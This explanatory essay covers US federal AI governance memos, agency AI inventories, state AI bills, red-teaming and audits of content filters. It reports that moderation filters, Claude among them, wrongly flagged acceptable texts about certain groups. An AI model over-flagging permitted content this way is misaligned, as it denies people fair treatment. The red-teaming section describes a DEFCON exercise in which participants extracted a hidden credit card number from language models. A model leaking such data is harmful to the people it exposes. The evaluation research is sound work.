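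The administration describes the change as removing obstacles. It contrasted its approach with "the risk-adverse approach of the previous administration", as quoted in Epstein Becker & Green's *New Federal Agency Policies and Protocols for Artificial Intelligence Utilization and Procurement*. A White House fact sheet quoted by MeriTalk recast the Chief AI Officers as "change agents and AI advocates". The administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan credited the memo with "reducing onerous rules".

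Some evidence suggests that agencies found the old rules hard to meet. According to BABL AI's *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024*, OMB granted one-year extensions for 206 uses, and agencies cited difficulties with independent evaluations and impact assessments. But the Trump AI memo still requires an impact assessment and an independent review of it. The memo lightened the rules mainly by cutting individual rights and anti-discrimination duties, and by giving agencies another year to comply.

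### The orders on disparate impact and "woke AI"

Two of Trump's executive orders from 2025 change what the Trump AI memo means in practice. In one of them, Executive Order 14281, he declared that disparate impact liability "violates our Constitution". Suppose the fraud software unintentionally flags Black claimants wrongly twice as often as white claimants. Under the Biden AI memo, the agency had to look for such a gap and reduce it if it amounted to harmful bias. Under the Trump AI memo, the agency must look for possible violations of civil rights law, and an official who follows the order may conclude that there is no violation without intent. Friedler and Selbst reply that the order misstates current law, and that disparate impact matters much more than intentional discrimination for algorithms.

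The second order, "Preventing Woke AI", came out alongside the AI Action Plan. It aims to stop agencies from buying language models designed to promote diversity, equity and inclusion in their answers, according to *5 points of bipartisan agreement on how to regulate AI* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025). The order would not apply to the fraud software, but it gives chatbot developers a commercial reason to avoid some adjustments they might otherwise present as bias reduction.

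In the same article, Friedler and Selbst still identify five points on which the administrations agree: identifying high-impact systems in advance, assigning responsibility within agencies, banning use without protections, requiring specific practices and publishing inventories. They regard these as a basis for state and federal legislation. They also warn that the administration often disregards written legal requirements and may not enforce its own.

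### Are intermediate instruments necessary?

Friedler and Selbst attribute the continuity to the government's need for an intermediate document, specific enough for OMB to check compliance and general enough for every agency to follow. A principle such as "AI should be safe" is too general for an agency head to act on, and OMB could not write a separate policy for each of about two thousand uses, which range from detecting invasive bullfrogs to predicting suicide among veterans. OMB has few specialists in medicine or policing, so it prescribes procedures and leaves the substance to the agencies. An administration with different values still faces the same coordination problem, so it has reason to keep the structure.

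Canada solves the problem differently, with a questionnaire that officials fill in to produce a risk score. Planned safeguards can lower the score. Systems with higher scores must go through more procedures and be approved by someone more senior. Canada's example supports the claim that governments need some such instrument, but it also shows that the instrument can take different forms. Coordination alone therefore cannot explain why the Trump administration kept so much of this particular memo.

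Statutes are part of the explanation. Congress ordered OMB in 2020 to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI, and in 2022 it repeated the order and wrote the inventories into law, so Trump could replace the memo but not simply abolish it. Some of the people were also the same. Michael Kratsios, who now leads OSTP, was chief technology officer in Trump's first term, and his deputy Lynne Parker had worked on AI at OSTP under both Trump and Biden. Friedler and Selbst acknowledge both explanations and still consider the structural explanation important, but a single handover between two presidents cannot show how much each factor contributed.

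Trump set out nine principles for federal AI in December 2020, and for more than three years agencies had to apply them without an OMB memo. Agencies wrote plans and published inventories, but FedScoop describes the early inventories as full of inconsistencies, delays and sometimes errors. The 2024 inventory, published after the memo, was generally better. This suggests that a memo helps agencies apply principles, though they can do so poorly without one.

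Friedler is also assessing her own work. She discloses in her author note that she helped write the Blueprint and contributed to the Biden AI memo. Anyone can check the textual comparison, so it does not depend on her judgement, but her claim that the memo has left a "lasting legacy" deserves more caution.

### The same rules at Veterans Affairs and Justice

Her article also contains the best evidence against reading too much into matching text. In the 2024 inventories, the Department of Veterans Affairs listed 229 uses of AI, of which 145 affected rights or safety. Almost all of those 145 had extensions, but the assessments the department had completed were detailed. For a model that predicts suicide risk, the department warned that clinicians might rely too heavily on the score and that biased predictions could cause care to be distributed unfairly. It also reported that the model's performance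 was declining and that an update was under way.

The Department of Justice listed 240 uses of AI, 140 of them affecting rights or safety, and took no extensions. It gave the key risks as "None" for every deployed use it had to assess, including biometric systems and ShotSpotter, which listens for gunshots. ShotSpotter is known to raise false alarms, and a report the department funded discusses that risk.

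Both departments were following the same memo. Friedler and Selbst see such variation as inherent in deferring to agencies, and conclude that the memos depend on each administration's willingness to enforce them. That is a serious limit, because OMB can easily check whether an agency has filled in a field but may lack the expertise to judge whether "None" is a credible answer.

### Why the totals differ

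Published figures on the growth of federal AI use vary widely. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives a rise of 105%, from 1,757 uses in 2024 to 3,611 in 2025. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* uses nearly the same 2025 total but a higher 2024 total. The first 2024 list omitted several agencies, including the Departments of Transportation and Education, and the 2024 total later rose to 2,133.

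Part of the remaining growth comes from changes in reporting. NASA reported 425 uses, up from 18, largely because it began to include research and development. Excluding NASA from both years, the rise is about 51%.

The totals also include planned, experimental and retired systems. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* counts only 1,040 of the 3,611 as deployed. But OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies certify some uses of common commercial products without listing each one, unless the use is high-impact.

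### What the 2026 deadline produced

Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to apply the minimum practices to high-impact systems or stop using them. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports mixed results from an inquiry to 28 agencies, some of which did not reply. Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and retired four others or moved them back to development. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended any use that did not comply.

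The Department of Energy reclassified two deployed systems as not high-impact, which freed them from the requirements, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. NASA said that its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but the independent review was still listed as unfinished in its inventory. The Departments of Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services had not posted updates when FedScoop published its report. At the time, Homeland Security was using Mobile Fortify, an app that agents use to photograph people and identify them by biometric matching.

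The consolidated 2025 inventory contains 445 high-impact uses, or 12% of the total, compared with about 16% in the equivalent categories a year earlier. By AI Analytics' count, agencies left the safeguard fields blank for about 71% of these uses and reported an established appeal process for only 16 of them. A blank field does not prove that a safeguard is missing, and many of the systems were not yet in use. At Veterans Affairs, only 90 of 215 high-impact uses were deployed. But the public cannot tell from the inventory whether most of these systems have the required protections.

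The Justice Department's AI inventory grew to 314 uses, and the department acknowledged withholding some information, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*. Friedler told FedScoop that she was "a little disappointed" with the 2025 inventories. Veterans Affairs, whose detailed entries she had praised, now published less about the risks of its AI uses. She said the department might be as careful as before, but that having less detail made her less confident of it.

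### The "principal basis" loophole

Agencies had decided that 110 uses presumed to be high-impact were not, often on the grounds that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Friedler told FedScoop that this can be "really hard to tell" when software informs a person who then decides, and that some officials may use the phrase as a loophole. She would ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That test would be easier to apply and closer to the Blueprint, though it would also cover many tools of little consequence. The weakness predates Trump, since OMB had already adopted the phrase in the Biden administration's AI memo.

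The Trump AI memo was still in use in August 2026, when the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, told agencies how to apply it to hiring. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that OPM concluded AI for evaluating applicants is usually not high-impact. OPM argued that if an official independently reviews the data and the reasoning before adopting the result, the justification for the decision comes from that review. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected that a tool's recommendations can still strongly influence who gets the job.

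OPM's argument is weakest for software that forwards only the best applications to a recruiter, like the hiring tool the Blueprint would cover. The recruiter may review those applications carefully and never open the others, so rejected applicants may get no independent review.

Inspectors have begun to question how agencies classify their systems. The Small Business Administration had identified no high-impact uses in its inventory, and in September its inspector general called for better classification, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, reports that an IT official at the Department of Agriculture considers human review untenable because of cuts. By OPM's reasoning, an agency without enough staff for independent review cannot use that review to keep its hiring tools out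 of the high-impact category.

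## Friedler's later positions on AI law, testing and schools

After leaving the White House, Friedler kept arguing for the kinds of safeguards she had helped put in the Blueprint. According to her CV, she was a senior policy fellow at Data & Society in the second half of 2023 and has advised two advocacy groups since 2024, one on civil rights and one on privacy. The CV also lists private advice to the offices of five Democratic senators and Bernie Sanders. The ACM's *Key Issues and Resources* describes the statements of the policy committee she chairs as "apolitical". She published the articles discussed here under her own name, and they give her views, not those of the committee or of Brookings.

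### Laws that build on existing work

In June 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, said the Senate was "starting from scratch" on AI regulation. Friedler and Janet Haven, the executive director of Data & Society, disagreed in an article for The Hill, *The Senate doesn’t need to start from scratch on AI legislation*. They pointed to the Blueprint, NIST's risk framework and bills that members of Congress had already drafted, such as the American Data Privacy and Protection Act. As a first step against discrimination, they wanted Congress to require independent assessments of AI systems.

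They showed that senators had plenty of text to work from, but did not show how to find the votes to pass it. A Republican negotiator said in The Washington Times (2024) that by January 2024 the Senate had given up on one major bill in favour of many limited ones. Congress was still trying to agree on a national privacy standard in April 2026, according to *April 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026).

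Friedler saw more movement in the states. In Brookings' *How California and other states are tackling AI legislation*, published in March 2023, she, Venkatasubramanian and Engler recommended that a state law should:

- cover any technology that makes, informs or supports critical decisions, however simple it is
- require impact assessments in advance, with some of the results made public
- apply to companies as well as government
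- give enforcement to agencies that know the sector, such as a health department for medical AI, with help from a technical office

They were responding to a California bill, AB 331, which let people sue when a tool violated their rights. They called this a key protection but also wanted regulators to set rules in advance. Friedler has advised legislators including the bill's sponsor, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan.

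The bill was narrower than their first recommendation. By April 2023 it covered tools that use AI and are at least "a controlling factor" in a decision, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Automated decision tools* (2023). That phrase is open to the same dispute as "principal basis" in the OMB memos. Business groups still found the bill too broad. They also objected to the right to sue, the penalties and the short time companies would get to fix a biased tool, according to Capitol Weekly's *AB 331 a lesson for future regulation of automated decision tools*. A committee shelved the bill in May 2023, and it died the following January, according to FastDemocracy's *Automated decision tools*.

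Friedler and her coauthors warned that setting up a commission to study AI could cause significant delay. Colorado set up such a commission and later passed a broad AI law, so a commission does not always replace legislation.

### Attempts to override state and city rules

The main argument against state laws is that companies would face different rules in each state. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned of a "parochial patchwork" in *Senate one step closer to passing 10-year halt on state AI regulation*. The sector-specific rules Friedler prefers would make this problem worse, since a company could answer to several agencies in every state. The 2023 article did not discuss this problem. But the ten-year halt that Congress considered in 2025 would have blocked state rules without replacing them with national ones.

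The Senate voted almost unanimously to drop the halt that summer, Mollenkamp reports in *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals*. In December 2025 Trump signed an order to identify state AI laws his administration considers too burdensome and to withhold some federal funds from the states that have them, according to Briefly's *Bipartisan pair of senators acknowledge need for federal AI standard*. In *2026 Chamber Technology Priorities* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked Congress to stop states from passing sweeping AI laws that affect other states. It estimated that laws like those of Colorado and California could reduce economic output by more than $50 billion and employment by a quarter of a million jobs. In Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now*, an advocate for AI safety laws described the fight over a federal override of state laws as still under way in August 2026.

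Cities face a similar conflict with their states. Pennsylvania law prevents Philadelphia from regulating driverless cars, which were the subject of a City Council hearing on May 12, 2026. Friedler urged independent safety and cybersecurity audits and a local channel for reporting incidents, according to a summary by Citizen Portal. "AI is not designed to work all the time," she told the council. PhillyVoice's *City Council committee holds first hearing on artificial intelligence use in Philadelphia* (2025) reports that she also testified at that hearing, in October 2025, and said that AI is not magic. Her CV lists earlier briefings for legislators in Maryland and California, and a closed session with the US House AI task force in June 2024.

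### Explaining AI to legislators

Friedler and Marc Aidinoff, a historian and former OSTP chief of staff, think officials are too hesitant because AI's creators sound so confident. Their *Analogies for AI policymaking*, published by Equitable Growth in March 2025, offers officials some comparisons. One is the line of best fit from school mathematics, which can predict a new student's college grades from past students' records. A health care tool that extended past patterns in this way underestimated Black patients' needs because it judged need by past spending, and hospitals had spent less on them.

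They reject comparing AI with human intelligence. They say the comparison distracts people from what a tool can do in a particular setting and has often reinforced racist and sexist hierarchies.

The analogies work better for tools that score people than for chatbots. Friedler and Aidinoff compare a language model to a table that counts phrases, and say that generative AI cannot produce anything "entirely unlike" what it has seen. But a table of counts has no entry for a question nobody has asked before, whereas current models can solve problems whose answers appear nowhere in their training data. The analogy also leaves out the stage of training in which people write and rate sample answers, which Friedler and Aidinoff mention elsewhere in the brief. A legislator relying on this analogy would understand why a chatbot repeats prejudices from the web, but would underestimate what it can do.

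Friedler and Aidinoff conclude that AI raises questions within familiar policy areas, such as consumer protection and discrimination. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also emphasises existing law, but concludes that it should be enough together with voluntary standards. Friedler's case for new rules therefore depends on her earlier point that preventing harm is better than litigating it.

### Why red-teaming is not enough

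Red-teaming means trying to make a system fail in order to find its flaws. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues wrote in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (2024) that it has quickly become the main way to test AI models. Friedler, Singh and colleagues had warned in *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms* (2023) against relying on it alone.

Some of them had observed a public exercise at DEFCON, a large security conference, in August 2023. More than 2,200 people, working in 50-minute slots, tried to make eight language models fail at 21 set tasks. The organisers had grouped the tasks by the Blueprint's principles. In one task, participants tried to extract a hidden credit card number, and more than a thousand submissions succeeded. Judges accepted about half of all submissions as showing a real flaw.

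The credit card task worked well because everyone could agree on what counted as a failure. Fairness is harder to test this way because people disagree about what it means. Also, a gap in hiring rates appears only across many applicants, so a tester looking for one bad answer could easily miss it. The organisers had fixed the tasks in advance, so the exercise could not reveal kinds of failure that nobody had thought of.

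Friedler and colleagues recommended combining red-teaming with impact assessments, external audits and public consultation. They wanted outsiders to have full access to the system, and testers to publish their findings and say what their methods cannot assess. They also said companies should set aside staff and money for repairs before red-teaming begins.

Three of her coauthors later worked on a larger study, *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025), which drew on 26 interviews and three public events. It was more positive about red-teaming. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *Red-Teaming for Public Interest AI*, the study found that red-teaming can be more effective while a system is still in development and can teach participants about the limits of AI. Neither finding contradicts the 2023 brief. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* supports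 the brief's central point that such tests can prove a system has a weakness but not that it has none.

A stronger objection is that the alternatives to red-teaming can also be done without substance, as when the Justice Department entered "None" for risks. A red team that extracts a credit card number has at least produced evidence that is hard to dismiss.

### Auditing the filters on AI-generated text

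Friedler has also done her own audits of the automated filters that companies use to block violent, hateful or sexual text, including text their AI systems generate. An audit she co-wrote in 2024 found that OpenAI's filter flagged many summaries of television episodes, even from some PG-rated shows. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues, 2024) compared five filters to see whether such mistakes affect some groups more than others. Its first three authors were Haverford undergraduates, and the Ford Foundation paid for part of the work. It won a best paper award at a conference in 2025.

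Their measure is a ratio, like the 80% rule. It divides the share of acceptable texts about a group that a filter wrongly flags by the share of all acceptable texts that it wrongly flags. A result of 1 means the filter wrongly flags acceptable texts about the group at the average rate. In one collection, Anthropic's model Claude, used as a filter, wrongly flagged 24.7% of the acceptable texts about men and about 8% of all acceptable texts, a ratio of about 3. Two of the filters return scores instead of flags, so for those the researchers compared median scores.

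The researchers used 543,859 short texts, mostly online comments and posts, and 23,722 texts chosen to resemble what people create with generative AI. The second collection combined OpenAI's test data with plot summaries of films and television episodes. The researchers used age ratings to decide which summaries should pass, reasoning that a summary of a PG-13 film is suitable for teenagers. They tagged texts for nine groups by searching for identity terms and by using Wikipedia and film databases.

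The table shows the group with the highest ratio for each filter.

| Filter | Comments and posts | Generative AI collection |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Non-Christian religions, 1.20 | Non-Christian religions, 3.58 |
| Jigsaw Perspective | LGBT people, 1.58 | Men, 1.22 |
| OpenAI (flags) | Non-Christian religions, 2.19 | Men, 5.05 |
| Llama Guard | White people, 2.33 | Non-Christian religions, 2.35 |
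| Anthropic | White people, 1.97 | Men, 2.96 |

The reasons for the mistakes often matched stereotypes. Filters tended to flag texts about disability as self-harm and texts about non-Christian religions as hate. Jigsaw's filter did best, which suggests that companies can reduce the problem. However, it checks only for toxicity, an easier task than the other filters have.

The claim that filters suppress texts about identity more than other texts doesn't hold for every filter and group. Once Proebsting and colleagues accounted for length and other differences, Google's filter gave slightly lower scores to texts about five of the nine groups. Only texts about non-Christian religions fared worse with every filter. One pair of figures also looks wrong. The paper gives Claude's overall error rate on comments and posts as 60% and its rate for texts about white people as 1.97 times that, which would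 mean that Claude wrongly flagged 118% of them.

The audit does not show how often chatbots block people's stories, because people wrote the film summaries and the researchers did not test complete products. The summaries also cannot show that a group's identity caused the mistakes, since films about some groups may contain more violence. A test with short phrases such as "hug gay" gives better evidence of cause, because only the identity word changed. OpenAI's filter wrongly flagged phrases about LGBT people at 3.59 times the overall rate and phrases about straight people at 1.83 times. It wrongly flagged almost no phrases about the other groups.

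The researchers measured only false alarms, so a filter that let everything through would have made no mistakes by their count. They accept that companies have good reason to be cautious, because AI-generated text has harmed people. Their results show who is disadvantaged by that caution, but not how much caution is right.

### Banning generative AI in schools

Friedler took a more drastic position on schools. In *Schools Went After Cellphones. Now It’s Time to Ban Generative AI* (2025), she and Nicol Turner Lee, who directs the Center for Technology Innovation at Brookings, called for an immediate ban on students' use of generative AI for essays, homework, study help and coding. They would exempt only classes about AI and keep the ban until researchers know how these tools affect learning and schools can protect children's wellbeing and privacy.

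They argue that students learn to think by writing the essay or solving the problem themselves, so a correct answer from a machine defeats the purpose. Their main evidence comes from Friedler's teaching. Some third-year students who had relied on AI in introductory programming courses stared at blank screens when she asked them to build an AI system. Computer science teachers call this the "junior-year wall".

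The example is a good reason for concern, but it had no comparison group. It also involves tools that write the program for the student, so it does not show the effect of a tutor that gives hints and withholds the answer. Friedler and Turner Lee also wrote that the tools were not advanced enough to help with third-year assignments. Coding tools have since improved a great deal, so students may now complete those assignments without having learned the skills, which would make the problem harder for teachers to notice.

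They admit that nobody yet knows whether every use of AI harms learning, so their case rests on who should bear the burden of proof. An opinion piece in Education Week (2026) supports them with the complaint that schools spent billions on technology before anyone demanded evidence that it worked. But researchers can't find out whether a tool helps unless some students use it, and the ban has no exception for trials.

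Brookings' *3 reasons why going slow to go fast is the right approach* takes the middle position that schools should slow down and rebuild parents' trust but can still use vetted tools. This would allow the trials, but it depends on schools' ability to tell which tools are good.

Friedler and Turner Lee say that equity requires both "ubiquitous access" to AI tools and equal protection from their misuse. A school ban provides only protection. Students whose families pay for AI at home could keep using it, while those who depend on school for access could not. The ban would protect these poorer students if the tools mostly harm learning, but they would lose the most if some of the tools help.

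The idea has since gained support. Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, leads more than 250 experts and organisations calling for a five-year pause in schools, according to Fortune. In September 2026 New York City banned student use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, as Klein (2026) reports. Both districts were responding to parents' concerns about technology in schools.

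These bans will be harder to enforce than the phone bans that Friedler and Turner Lee took as their model. A school can lock phones away, but companies are building generative AI into many of the programs students already use. Victor Lee, an education professor at Stanford, told Klein that switching it off for whole schools may be impossible. The Los Angeles policy covers school-issued devices, according to Fairplay's *Welcoming LA Schools’ Ban on Student GenAI Use on School Devices* (2026), so students can still use AI for homework on their own devices. In a 2025 College Board survey cited by Scientific American, 84% of high school students said they used AI for schoolwork.
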